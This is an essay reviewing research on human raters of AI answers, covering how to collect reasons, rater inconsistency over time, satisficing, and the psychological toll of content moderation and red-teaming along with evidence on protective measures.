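Asking raters for evidence before they choose is safer than asking for an explanation. If accuracy comes first in the guidelines, a rater can copy the boiling point from each pasta answer and check it before she chooses. This fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that looking for particular errors first helps. Wu also recommends that raters state their criteria before they choose an answer, although the swapping experiment didn't test this. The criteria should be few and come from the guidelines, because the students who invented their own reasons and those who judged every attribute both moved away from the experts' judgments.

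Asking raters for their reasons after they choose suits a developer who wants to understand disagreements. During a pilot, McDonnell and colleagues found that the crowd's ratings agreed with one researcher's ratings but not with the official expert labels. They examined those labels closely but couldn't explain them, and they abandoned the dataset. They believed that a short piece of evidence beside each expert label might have explained the disagreement.

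A rater should record her own choice before she sees anyone else's argument. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), explanations written by language models changed people's ratings of how plausible an answer was. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used this order in a study of AI agents that write messages on a user's behalf. Raters compared two messages, marked whether each leaked private information or left out something important, chose the better one and wrote down why. They saw an AI-generated list of the information in each message only after this, with no opinion about which details were private, and could then revise their labels and reasons.

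This lets a rater correct an oversight without telling her what to think. It would have suited the participant in Arzberger and colleagues' study who had second thoughts about a job advertisement. A developer should keep both answers on the screen while the rater writes, and store her first label and the revised one to see what changed.

Reasons collected this way may also help an AI system that judges new answers. Tamber and colleagues gave AI judges the human labels and explanations for two earlier messages in the same situation. The judges' average pairwise agreement about leaks then rose from 0.47 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the judges received the labels and explanations together, so this result can't show how much the explanations contributed.

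Developers shouldn't ask for reasons for some comparisons. Lambert's two goldfish poems are an example, if the developer only wants to know which one people enjoy more. Requiring a reason might lead raters to favour the neat couplets because rhyme is easy to mention. Reasons that nobody will read are also hard to justify when raters are already careful. If a comparison takes two minutes and the reason adds 30 seconds, the same budget pays for a fifth fewer labels.

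A developer could instead record what raters do as they read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes a dataset that pairs each preference with an estimate of which words the rater looked at. In one example, the user wanted interesting flavourings for beef patties. The rater focused on a claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, and chose the answer that contained it. A developer couldn't tell from this record whether the rater found the claim funny or was just trying to make sense of it.

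## Staying consistent over hours and weeks

The rater who chose the mayonnaise answer on Monday might choose the other one on Thursday. Most preference datasets can't show this because each rater answers a question only once. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which only 56 reported whether people agreed with their own earlier labels.

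### How far raters agree with themselves

How consistently annotators repeat their own decisions depends heavily on the task. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes one person marking up the grammar of medieval Latin documents. When the same phrases came up again weeks or months later, the annotator made the same decisions more than 99% of the time, despite having no record of the earlier ones. Grammar leaves little room for opinion, and the paper acknowledges that repeated phrases are the easiest case.

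Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale. When raters saw a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. This is good evidence of stability, although one point is a quarter of the scale's range.

Experts were less consistent in *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description* (2026), where they twice checked AI descriptions of the same 30 video clips for errors. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with themselves in Italian was 0.66 for wording that sounded like English but only 0.19 for a missing name. A missing name is hardly a matter of taste, so the experts may have overlooked some of these errors on one pass.

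A changed label can also be a sign of learning. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own old ones, but 0.68 with each other. They seem to have arrived at a similar understanding of the task, since carelessness would probably have made them agree less. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) tests for this kind of learning by having people label the same texts before and after the main job.

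People's general wishes may be steadier than their particular judgements. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, 92% agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences. But the researchers showed them the old statement before asking, and the choice-blindness experiments suggest that people readily accept a view presented as their own.

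The same participants talked to four models at once, then ranked the conversations and scored them on a slider. The highest-scoring model also ranked first only 68.8% of the time. Guessing would have produced 25%, so the two methods measured something in common, but nearly a third of the favourites changed within a single session.

### Four explanations for a score

*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should find out whether raters have preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. The paper draws on sixty years of survey research to distinguish four kinds of response.

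A **genuine preference** is a view the rater already holds. She gives roughly the same answer a week later, or when the question is worded differently.

A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone who has no view on the matter. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same policy question, asked months apart, were almost unrelated.

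A **constructed preference** is one that the rater forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A rater who sees a chatbot refuse to discuss a politician may think of caution one day and unhelpfulness the next. A classic sign of a constructed preference is that people choose A over B but rate B higher when they score each separately.

A **measurement artefact** comes from a fault in the task or in how the rater carries it out, such as a misread slider. Ghafouri and colleagues also include cases where raters understand a word differently. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Each can answer consistently, so asking them again wouldn't reveal the problem.

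Non-attitudes mostly add random error to training data, but constructed preferences can add a systematic bias if the screen draws every rater's attention to the same feature.

### The same answer, scored twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the four types in real data using PRISM, a collection of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Participants wrote their own prompts and scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), the slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 that participants couldn't see, and the instructions said there were no right or wrong answers.

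The researchers found 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. The average difference was 35 points. In one case, a person typed "Hello", the model greeted them and offered help, and the person scored this same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

| Classification | Cases | Example, with one person's scores |
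|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A correct explanation of whether one can bury a geocache: 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the user's question: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 |

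The 57% applies only to these 44 cases, which the researchers selected because the scores differed. It isn't an estimate of how common non-attitudes are among preference labels, and Ghafouri and colleagues say their method can't provide one. The sample is also smaller than it looks, since someone who gives three different scores to one greeting can supply three of the 44 pairs.

The researchers did the sorting themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They thought this implausible for greetings and thanks, and classified all 18 such exchanges as non-attitudes. They present this pattern as support for their categories, but the method largely guaranteed it. The person who scored "Hello" might have disliked a bland greeting, or been playing with the slider.

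Some of the repeats may not have been scored on separate occasions. Kirk and colleagues describe how PRISM participants scored two answers from the same model at every turn after the first, and short replies can easily come out identical. One of the 44 cases is a "You're welcome" in the middle of a conversation about advice, scored 100 and 50. If the participant saw both copies on one screen, the scores are still odd, but they aren't evidence that the participant's view changed over time.

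### Why PRISM has two very different rates

Ghafouri and colleagues also counted how often the same person's scores for similar items differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM this happened in 136 of 683 pairs, or 19.9%. Yet they report that it happened in 56.4% of the median rater's own pairs.

Two such figures can differ and both be correct, because the pooled rate gives every pair equal weight, while the median gives every rater equal weight. Suppose one rater has nine inconsistent pairs out of 90, and two others each have three out of five. The pooled rate is 15%, but the median rater's rate is 60%.

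That can't be the whole explanation. In an earlier version of the results, only 103 raters, about 27%, had any inconsistent pair, which would make the median zero. The 56.4% seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs in the paper's appendix, where the overall rate is 54.9%.

Most pairs in the larger pool are probably different answers to the same prompt. At the start of each PRISM conversation, a participant scored up to four different models' answers to one prompt, which makes up to six pairs. Across 8,011 conversations, that comes to at most about 48,000 pairs, close to the size of the larger pool. A consistent rater can give a good answer 90 and a poor one 40, so the 56.4% is weak evidence that the typical rater contradicts herself.

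Even the 19.9% may overstate how often raters contradicted themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater may have had a good reason to change her score.

### The same request in different words

Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset built by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), to study the effect of wording. A hundred people each scored 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Ghafouri's team found three pairs among these prompts that they considered equivalent requests in different words.

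In 70.8% of the 281 comparisons, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other. In 16.7%, they were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the same request. The researchers treat such differences as constructed preferences, in which the technical wording prompts a different judgement each time.

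The result varied considerably between pairs of prompts. Differences of more than 30 points occurred in 24.2% of comparisons for the reactor prompts and 22.2% for two questions about finding flaws in software, but in only 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives.

One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the pairing of the software questions is doubtful. One question specifies finding weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps. Elsewhere in the study, a stated safe purpose counts as a reason to judge a prompt less harmful.

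PluriHarms also has no baseline, because nobody scored exactly the same prompt twice. Some of the 16.7% may be ordinary random variation in how people use a 100-point scale. Its follow-up survey had only 15 participants, and two of them (about 13%) changed a score by 15 points or more when the wording changed.

### Whether less consistent raters are more lenient

Random inconsistency would mostly average out over many labels. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because the less consistent PluriHarms raters also judged prompts to be less harmful. They measured each rater's consistency within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

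Inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of her scores

A ratio near 0 means a rater scores everything in the theme alike. A ratio near 1 means her scores vary as much within the theme as in general, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Raters with lower ratios tended to give higher average harm scores (a correlation of −0.65). The more consistent half scored prompts 13.19 points higher on average than the other half.

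This ratio compares scores for different prompts, not repeated scores for one prompt. Suppose some prompts are about self-harm and others about tax, and both groups range from innocent to dangerous. A rater who gives every self-harm prompt 90 and every tax prompt 30 has a ratio of 0. A second rater, who scores each prompt by how dangerous it is, from 10 to 90 in both groups, has a ratio of about 1, although she has read more carefully and might repeat every score exactly. She also looks more lenient, because her average score is 50 and the first rater's is 60.

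PluriHarms is especially prone to this problem because Li and colleagues chose prompts at many levels of harm. The correlation may therefore show that some raters react to the topic and others to the details, and it doesn't establish that unreliable people are lenient.

According to the paper's appendix, removing the less consistent half of the raters changed the majority verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt, counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful", and compared the results with draws from all the raters. Removing the more consistent half instead changed the verdict on 11 prompts. The paper's headline figure for removing the less consistent raters is 18.6%, which probably comes from adding the two counts to get 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

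Some changes were also likely however the researchers divided the raters, because Li and colleagues filled the dataset with borderline prompts. The 13-point difference is between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that amount.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that their raters' inconsistencies weren't just due to inattention, because they remained among people who passed attention checks and depended on the content. But a person can pass a check and lose focus later, most likely on something as dull as "Hello", so inattention could also explain the link with content.

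Another objection is that developers could solve this with better statistics, for example by estimating how noisy each rater is and giving noisy raters less weight. The researchers reply that the four types need different remedies. A non-attitude contains no preference to recover, whereas a constructed preference may still be informative if the wording stays the same. This is a good argument for separating the categories, even though the counts are unreliable. The researchers also argue that inconsistency pushes harm scores in one direction, but this relies on the disputed correlation. They leave open whether removing inconsistent labels would improve a reward model.

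### The hour, the shift and the previous answer

Much larger datasets can show how judgements change during ordinary work. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) analysed labels that Microsoft collected for its search engine, Bing. Raters scored how well a web page answered a search, and the researchers converted the scores to a 100-point scale. The raters had passed a qualifying test, and they were paid by the hour, so they had little reason to rush.

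| What changed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Time of day | From 3.8 points below average to 2.7 above |
| Day of the week | From 1.0 point below average to 1.2 above |
| Each extra hour in a session | 1.1 points higher |
| Each extra kind of task in a day | 0.3% less agreement with known correct answers |

The lowest scores came between two and six in the morning. The pattern held after the researchers allowed for differences between individual raters, so it wasn't just that harsher raters worked at night. The researchers suggest mood or tiredness as possible causes. Differences of a few points matter at Bing because a new version of the search engine often improves scores by no more than that.

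A shift of this kind does less harm when a rater compares two answers side by side. If a late-night mood lowers both scores by four points, the difference between them stays the same. The shift matters more when a developer collects scores for one model at lunchtime and for another at 3 a.m.

Fatigue can affect comparisons in other ways. As a session went on, Bing's raters gave higher scores, varied them less and spent less time on each page. Thomas and colleagues interpret this as falling effort, since a tired rater may find it easier to assume that a page is good enough than to check it. Practice could also explain the faster work, but it wouldn't obviously explain the higher scores. The upward drift in scores was strongest at the start and end of the working day and reversed during the night, so a developer couldn't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount for each hour worked.

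The first judgement of a session also influenced the next few, an effect known as anchoring. When a rater's first label was "bad", later labels in that session were 9% more likely than usual to be "bad" and 14% less likely to be "perfect". When the first label was "perfect", later labels were 47% more likely to be "perfect".

The match with the first label was strongest on the second page and faded to chance after about ten pages. This decline is better evidence of anchoring than the percentages are, because a generous rater would produce similar percentages by giving "perfect" often, but would keep doing so all session.

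The previous item can also push a rater the other way. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, by Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, reports both effects across three datasets. A mediocre answer may look good after a terrible one, or a rater who has just said "yes" three times may feel that a "no" is due. If every rater sees the items in the same order, they are all pushed in the same direction, so giving each rater a different order is safer.

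Switching between tasks was associated with slightly worse work among raters at Bing, but the cause is unclear. Switching may break a rater's concentration, or raters may switch because they are struggling. Some switch because the system has blocked them for making too many mistakes.

All of these effects are much smaller than the differences between people. In one of Thomas and colleagues' models, individual raters' typical scores ranged from 7 to 79. Raters also contradict themselves, even in studies that weren't looking for time effects. In earlier work that the researchers cite, people who saw a near-copy of a document they had already judged gave it a different label 15% to 24% of the time. All this evidence concerns web search, and the effects could be much larger or smaller for chatbot answers.

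*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports a similar drift in hate speech labelling. Raters became less likely to label a statement hateful or offensive as they worked through a task, and the change was statistically significant but small. The raters may have grown tired, or mild insults may have looked less serious after many worse ones. Distress can also shift judgement, so the change is hard to attribute to one cause.

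The layout of the questions made a more visible difference in an earlier experiment by Beck and three co-authors. When raters judged hate speech and offensive language on one screen, they labelled 41.3% of tweets as hate speech. With the questions on separate screens, the figure was 46.6% if hate speech came first and 39.3% if it came second. Someone who has already called a tweet offensive may feel she has dealt with it. Scoring an answer for helpfulness before harm could affect a rater similarly, though this experiment didn't test that.

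### Settling for good enough

Survey researchers call it satisficing when people settle for an acceptable answer without doing the work of finding the best one. In a comparison task, a satisficing rater might stop reading at the first noticeable difference and choose on that basis. On a long form, she might tick the same box all the way down, which is known as straightlining. Beck notes that survey researchers know this habit well but have seldom studied it in annotation.

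Even a diligent rater may work like this if she is paid per comparison. Suppose a company pays $1 for each one. A rater who takes three minutes earns $20 an hour. If she spends another three minutes checking a date in one of the answers, the company gets a better label for the same $1, but her pay falls to $10 an hour. Crowd workers have a strong incentive to skip such checks. Beck cites an analysis of a workers' forum in which money was by far their most important motive.

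A time limit can prevent a careful check even when the rater is willing to do one unpaid. The Gemini rater whose time for each task was halved could save minutes on reading or checking, and a reviewer would find it hard to tell which.

There are reasons to expect pay and time limits to change labels, but limited evidence of how much. Ghafouri and colleagues list time pressure as a cause of satisficing but didn't test it. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among workers with less training and more reason to hurry, but had no such group to compare. Their own raters sped up during a session even though hourly pay gave them no incentive to rush, evidently because they still got tired.

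Raters sometimes satisfice because they have to answer even when there is no good answer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" or "cannot judge" button that raters can use without penalty. In surveys, adding a "don't know" option can change the results dramatically. But if raters are paid per task and earn as much for pressing the button as for making a careful comparison, pressing it would be the quickest way to earn money, so a developer would need to watch how often each rater used it.

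Satisficing can even make a rater more consistent. A rater who always picks the longer answer would score perfectly on a check that repeats items to see whether her labels change, while one who weighs accuracy against kindness may reach a different balance on different days.

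## Working with disturbing material and playing hostile roles

Disturbing material can stay with a rater after her shift ends, whereas tiredness usually passes with rest. A rater who judges whether an answer about painkillers would help someone overdose has to read it closely. A red-teamer who poses as a thriller writer also has to imagine what a dangerous person would want, and then ask for it. The reading may leave her with unwanted memories, and playing the part may also change how she sees herself.

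Most of the research is on content moderators, who do a related job. They decide whether posts on social media and similar sites break the rules, and they may review hundreds of violent or abusive images a day.

### How distressed moderators are

For *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (2024), Spence and colleagues recruited moderators through professional networks and social media, and encouraged them to share the survey with coworkers. Of the 213 who started it, 188 completed the CORE-10, ten questions about distress in the past week that cover anxiety, depression, trauma and everyday functioning. Each answer scores from 0 to 4.

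Of the moderators, 34.6% had moderate to severe distress, and 53% scored above 11, a cut-off that separates clinical from non-clinical groups. In total, 93.1% were outside the healthy range, including people with milder symptoms. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites the same survey but wrongly gives 93.1% as the share with moderate to severe distress.

Moderators who saw something distressing every day scored higher than those who saw it less than once a month. After the researchers allowed for age, sex, location and time in the job, the difference was 3.35 points out of 40. It fell to 1.07 points, too little to distinguish from chance, when they also allowed for three working conditions:

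| Working condition | Difference in distress score |
|---|---|
| Talks to colleagues about distressing content | 3.8 points lower |
| Gets feedback on how the work helps users | 3.1 points lower |
| Feels bad about taking breaks | 3.5 points higher |

Spence and colleagues conclude that supportive coworkers and feedback soften the effect of the content. That is plausible, but if the moderators who see the worst material also have the least support, controlling for support will shrink the apparent effect of the material even if support protects nobody. Distress could also come first, since someone who is already unwell may stop talking to coworkers or, as the researchers acknowledge, have trouble leaving the work alone.

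The survey can't establish how common distress is among moderators in general, because moderators chose whether to take part. If 20% of all moderators are distressed, and they are twice as likely as others to fill in a survey about mental health, a third of the completed surveys will come from distressed moderators. The survey could also underestimate distress, since the worst affected may already have left the job.

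Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, repeated the research with moderators at one international company. More than a quarter had moderate to severe distress, so the earlier result doesn't seem to be due entirely to recruiting participants through social media. Without a comparison group of people in similar jobs, it is still hard to know how much of the distress came from the content.

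### A comparison with data labellers

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 moderators in the United States with 26 data labellers and technical support staff whose jobs gave them no reason to expect distressing content. The two groups had similar incomes, education and working hours. Participants filled in questionnaires and had diagnostic interviews with trained interviewers. A clinical team then reviewed the interviewers' judgements.

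The researchers looked for depression, alcohol problems and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include intrusive memories and avoiding reminders of the traumatic event.

| Measure | Moderators | Labellers and support staff |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire score suggests PTSD | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Interview finds current PTSD | 5.3% | 0% |
| Questionnaire score suggests depression | 42.1% | 30.8% |
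| Interview finds a current mood disorder | 15.8% | 0% |
| Interview finds major depression at some time in life | 57.9% | 26.9% |
| Questionnaire score suggests hazardous drinking | 10.5% | 38.5% |

The questionnaires suggested PTSD in five moderators, but the interviewers diagnosed it in only one. Questionnaire results are therefore a poor guide to how many people have a disorder. Gauthier and colleagues point out that moderators' rates of probable depression are far above the general population's rates of depression, which are at most about 10%, but nearly a third of the comparison group also passed the questionnaire's threshold.

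The paper reports that moderators were eight times as likely as the other group to have a current mood disorder. That figure is based on three moderators who had one and nobody in the other group who did. If three of the 45 participants had a disorder for reasons unrelated to their jobs, all three would be moderators about 7% of the time.

Interviewers also gave the moderators much higher scores for PTSD symptoms, but the comparison was uneven. The interviewers rated these symptoms only in people whose experiences counted as trauma under the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The manual counts repeated exposure to the details of traumatic events through a screen only if it is part of someone's work. All 19 moderators qualified, but only one of the other 26 participants did, and the rest seem to have scored zero automatically.

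The difference in past depression is harder to dismiss, though some moderators may have been depressed before they took the job. Nobody had assessed them before they started, and Gauthier and colleagues say they can't show that moderation caused the problems. Three months later, the two groups no longer differed significantly in depression.

### Exposure among workers in Kenya

In December 2024, The Guardian reported that a psychiatrist in Nairobi had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook content in Kenya. The diagnoses were part of a lawsuit against Facebook's owner, Meta, and the contractor that had employed the moderators. A clinician's diagnosis is better evidence about a particular person than a questionnaire score. But people who join a lawsuit over psychological harm are more likely than other moderators to have suffered it, so these diagnoses don't show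 how common PTSD is among moderators.

In *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) surveyed a broader group of 134 data workers in Kenya. In December 2025, the workers answered ten questions sent through a workers' collective's messaging channel. Eighty-nine said they saw graphic content, 60 of them every day. Workers who saw it more often didn't earn more.

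The survey measured how often people saw graphic content, not whether it distressed them. It also can't show how much graphic content people see when rating AI answers. Half of the respondents (67) moderated content, 120 labelled data and 33 checked users' preferences, and many did several of these jobs. Exposure was especially common among the moderators.

### Applying this evidence to raters

*Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) notes that only a few very recent studies have tried to measure or improve content moderators' wellbeing, and that there is little agreement on what to measure. None of the studies described here separately measured distress among people who compare AI answers, so claims that preference rating causes trauma often rely on evidence about moderators.

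Moderators see many photographs and videos of real events, while raters often read model-generated text about invented events. Text may be easier to put out of mind, and reading about a fictional assault may not count as trauma under the diagnostic manual. But a rater may have to read two accounts of the same assault closely enough to decide which is better written and explain why, whereas a moderator can sometimes reject a photograph at a glance.

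### Acting a harmful person

Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming carries a further risk because the worker helps create the disturbing material. They call this "interactional labour". The red-teamer imagines how a malicious person would behave and plays that person in conversation with the model. She then considers what harm the answers could do, documents them and starts again.

This work can cause moral injury, which is lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes is wrong. A red-teamer might feel guilty for writing a racist message, even though she wrote it to expose a fault. She might also feel guilty if she reported the fault and the developer released the model without fixing it.

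Pendse and colleagues also draw on a psychological theory that people become distressed when the person they think they are doesn't match the person they want to be or ought to be. A red-teamer who thinks of herself as kind may wonder why she is so good at sounding cruel. Professional actors can also have trouble separating themselves from their roles. Pendse and colleagues describe actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees and began to have similar symptoms in daily life.

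Pendse and colleagues first cite research on real violence as evidence that taking part is worse than watching. American veterans who had killed someone in war had more PTSD symptoms than those who hadn't, even after researchers allowed for how much violence they had seen. The comparison is distant because a red-teamer doesn't injure anyone and knows she is talking to a machine.

A virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment is a closer comparison. Participants gave what looked like electric shocks to a computer-generated woman when she made mistakes in a memory test. They knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. Their reactions were weaker when she communicated only by text, though still above their normal level. This suggests that a simulated victim can upset people, but physical stress during a test is very different from shame that lasts for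 months.

A red-teamer's beliefs about the purpose of the work probably matter as well. If she thinks of an ugly conversation as a safety test, she may feel no more guilt than a locksmith who picks a lock at the owner's request. But knowing the purpose may not help much if success makes her think that she has a cruel imagination.

### What red-teamers have reported

*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) is the main interview study that Pendse and colleagues cite. According to Pendse and colleagues, it found that red-teamers experienced guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and other symptoms of trauma, and that they felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job. One worker described the work as "scarring their brain for money".

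These accounts are good evidence that some people suffer, but they can't show how many do. The researchers interviewed 22 content workers in the summer of 2023, recruiting them through referrals and contacts at technology companies. Only seven did any red-teaming. Six of those seven also labelled data, and three of the six moderated content as well. This overlap makes it difficult to separate the effects of playing a hostile role from those of reading disturbing material in other tasks.

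Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who had both done red-teaming, wrote in The Boston Globe in 2024 that the work took "a deep emotional toll" and that they expected to remember one gruesome image for far too long.

Anthropic's researchers reported a different experience in a 2022 paper on red-teaming. They measured red-teamers' wellbeing in several ways and found that the red-teamers felt positively about the task, as Pendse and colleagues acknowledge. Red-teaming can involve humour and puzzle-solving, so there is no reason to assume that it upsets everyone.

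Both reports could be accurate. Someone can enjoy outwitting a model in the afternoon and have a nightmare that night about what it wrote. People who dislike the task may also stop doing it, so those left to answer questions about it would tend to view it more favorably. A study could help explain the difference by following red-teamers from before their first session until some months after their last, and comparing them with raters who did other work.

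### Which protections researchers have tested

Employers and researchers have proposed many ways to protect people who do this work, often taking them from journalism, theatre or social work. Few have been tested in randomised trials, and the existing trials mostly involve members of the public looking briefly at images.

| Protection | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Warnings before exposure | Experiments with the public found no calming effect |
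| Choice to decline a task | No trial with raters or red-teamers |
| Daily exposure limits | Surveys only, with mixed results |
| Blurring and greyscale | Randomised tests in simulated moderation found no benefit |
| Imagining a protective barrier | A randomised test found no consistent benefit |
| Stepping out of role | Theatre practice; no trial with red-teamers |
| Peer support | Surveys link it to lower distress |
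| Counselling | Surveys found no clear benefit from using it |

**Informed consent and opting out.** A rater can't make an informed choice if the developer tells her only that a project contains "sensitive content". The wording may also affect how she copes. PsyPost's *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* describes an experiment in which people saw a detailed warning, a vague warning or only an age restriction before watching a distressing film. Neither warning made them less anxious, but over the next three days the vague-warning group had significantly more intrusive memories than the detailed-warning group.

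Takarangi, Bridgland and Simister (2023), in *A nervous wait*, studied the blurred screens and warnings that Instagram puts over sensitive pictures. The screens made people anxious beforehand and didn't soften their reactions to the pictures. Developers therefore shouldn't count a warning as protection for someone who goes on to do the task.

The main purpose of a warning is to let people refuse. A rater needs to know whether she will read about suicide, sexual violence or child abuse, and whether she will have to play the person responsible. She also needs to be able to leave without losing paid work, because someone who can't afford to refuse has no real choice. Earlier research that Takarangi and colleagues cite found that people typically choose to uncover screened content, so a skip button alone may not reduce exposure much.

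Spence and colleagues' survey gives some support for limiting how often people see distressing content, though the link between frequency and harm disappeared when they accounted for working conditions. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between symptoms and daily hours of exposure, either in their American group or among 166 moderators working for contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. But the most common exposure was two or three hours a day, perhaps because employers had already set limits. The study therefore can't show that eight hours would be as safe as two.

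Pendse and colleagues report that journalists compare traumatic material to radiation and keep track of their dose. The guidance they cite lists changes for journalists to watch for in themselves, such as drinking more, crying more easily or doubting the point of the work. A red-teamer could use the same signs to decide when to stop. The comparison doesn't give a safe number of hours, and people may react very differently to the same exposure.

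**Blurring and greyscale.** Meta lets moderators blur images or remove the colour, and both colour and detail can make a picture more upsetting. However, *No Evidence of Protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) cites recent independent research that found no protection from either tool in simulated moderation. Viewers may imagine the missing detail. Earlier tests had mixed results, with some benefit when people could adjust the blur themselves, so adjustable blur may still help even though fixed blur didn't. Greyscale wouldn't help a rater who reads text.

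**Imagining a barrier.** One ritual from journalism that Pendse and colleagues describe is imagining bulletproof glass between oneself and the screen. McDonough and colleagues tested this with 202 crowd workers, who judged whether 32 images, most of them disturbing, broke rules like Facebook's. The researchers randomly assigned some of the workers to imagine the glass and reminded them of it three times.

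Imagining the glass didn't reduce anxiety or bad mood. In a five-minute reading task afterwards, people who had imagined it reported an average of 9.4 intrusive memories of the images, compared with 9.9 in the other group. They rated their memories as less vivid, less unwanted and less intrusive, but the researchers found no significant difference in how distressing the memories were.

The 40 people who thought the glass had helped became more anxious during the task than the 60 who didn't. They may have been more sensitive to the images from the start, and so more eager to believe that something was protecting them. McDonough and colleagues concluded that nobody should recommend the technique. Only 13 participants reported any experience as moderators, and one short session can't rule out a benefit over months of work. Still, workers' belief that a technique helps them appears to be weak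 evidence that it does.

**Stepping out of role.** Actors use "de-roling" to leave a character behind after a performance, for example by moving to another room or thinking of the character as a separate person. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers who work from home could use one username and chat program for hostile roles and others for everything else. Afterwards, they could meet to talk about how the roles felt, in the hope of finding that others react the same way.

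De-roling suits the problem Pendse and colleagues describe, because it aims to keep the role from affecting how someone sees herself. But it may be hard to do. A participant at a public red-teaming event in 2023 said that people got more interesting results by drawing on their own experience. If a red-teamer uses memories of being bullied to play a bully, changing her username may not create much distance. Nobody appears to have tested de-roling with red-teamers, and its long use in theatre doesn't show that it prevents moral injury.

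A trial would be fairly simple. A company could randomly assign red-teamers to spend the last 15 minutes of each session either de-roling or taking an ordinary paid break. It could then record their nightmares, intrusive memories and feelings of shame for several weeks. The comparison with a break is needed because any benefit of de-roling might come from spending 15 minutes away from the screen.

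**Peer support.** Talking to colleagues is one of the measures that the surveys support most consistently. Spence and colleagues linked it to lower distress, and Gauthier and colleagues found that moderators in the international group who had told more people about their work had fewer symptoms of depression. These are only associations, and people who feel well may find it easier to talk. But colleagues already understand the work, and talking to them requires few resources.

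Confidentiality agreements can discourage red-teamers from talking to peers about distressing work. Pendse and colleagues suggest that an agreement may cover the faults a red-teamer finds but not her feelings about finding them, so red-teamers from different companies might be able to support one another. A worker would need her employer to confirm this before relying on it. Peer supporters also need time and pay for this work, since listening to other people's worst experiences can be distressing.

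Telling people what their work achieved could also help. Pendse and colleagues recommend telling red-teamers which safety features came from their work. This fits Spence and colleagues' finding that moderators who heard how their work helped users were less distressed. Such feedback may be especially useful for someone who feels ashamed of a conversation she had to write. Cheerful material during breaks is less promising, since McDonough and colleagues describe a test in which experienced moderators became more stressed when shown images such as baby animals.

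Pendse and colleagues cite a survey in which moderators with access to mental health services were less distressed, but those who used the services were no less distressed. Counselling may still have helped, because people usually seek it when they feel bad, so users of a good service may be more distressed than colleagues who never needed it. Spence and DeMarco call for broader evaluation of these services.

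Some moderators avoid counselling because they fear that the counsellor will report them to their employer, or that describing the content will traumatise the counsellor. Pendse and colleagues recommend keeping counsellors separate from the company and offering exercises, such as private journaling, that don't require workers to describe what they saw. Spence's *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* recommends support that has helped in comparable professions, including teaching workers about common reactions to trauma.

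Gauthier and colleagues suggest training people to question negative thoughts, because such thoughts were the strongest predictor of later symptoms. Their measure includes thoughts of being a failure or having a bleak future, which are also typical of depression, so it may have predicted depression partly by detecting it early. Therapies that address these thoughts can treat depression, but that doesn't show that a course for healthy raters would prevent it.

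McDonough and colleagues report that during three months of an existing resilience training programme for moderators, burnout and trauma symptoms stayed about the same and resilience fell slightly. The training may still have helped if symptoms would otherwise have risen, but a before-and-after comparison can't show whether they would have.

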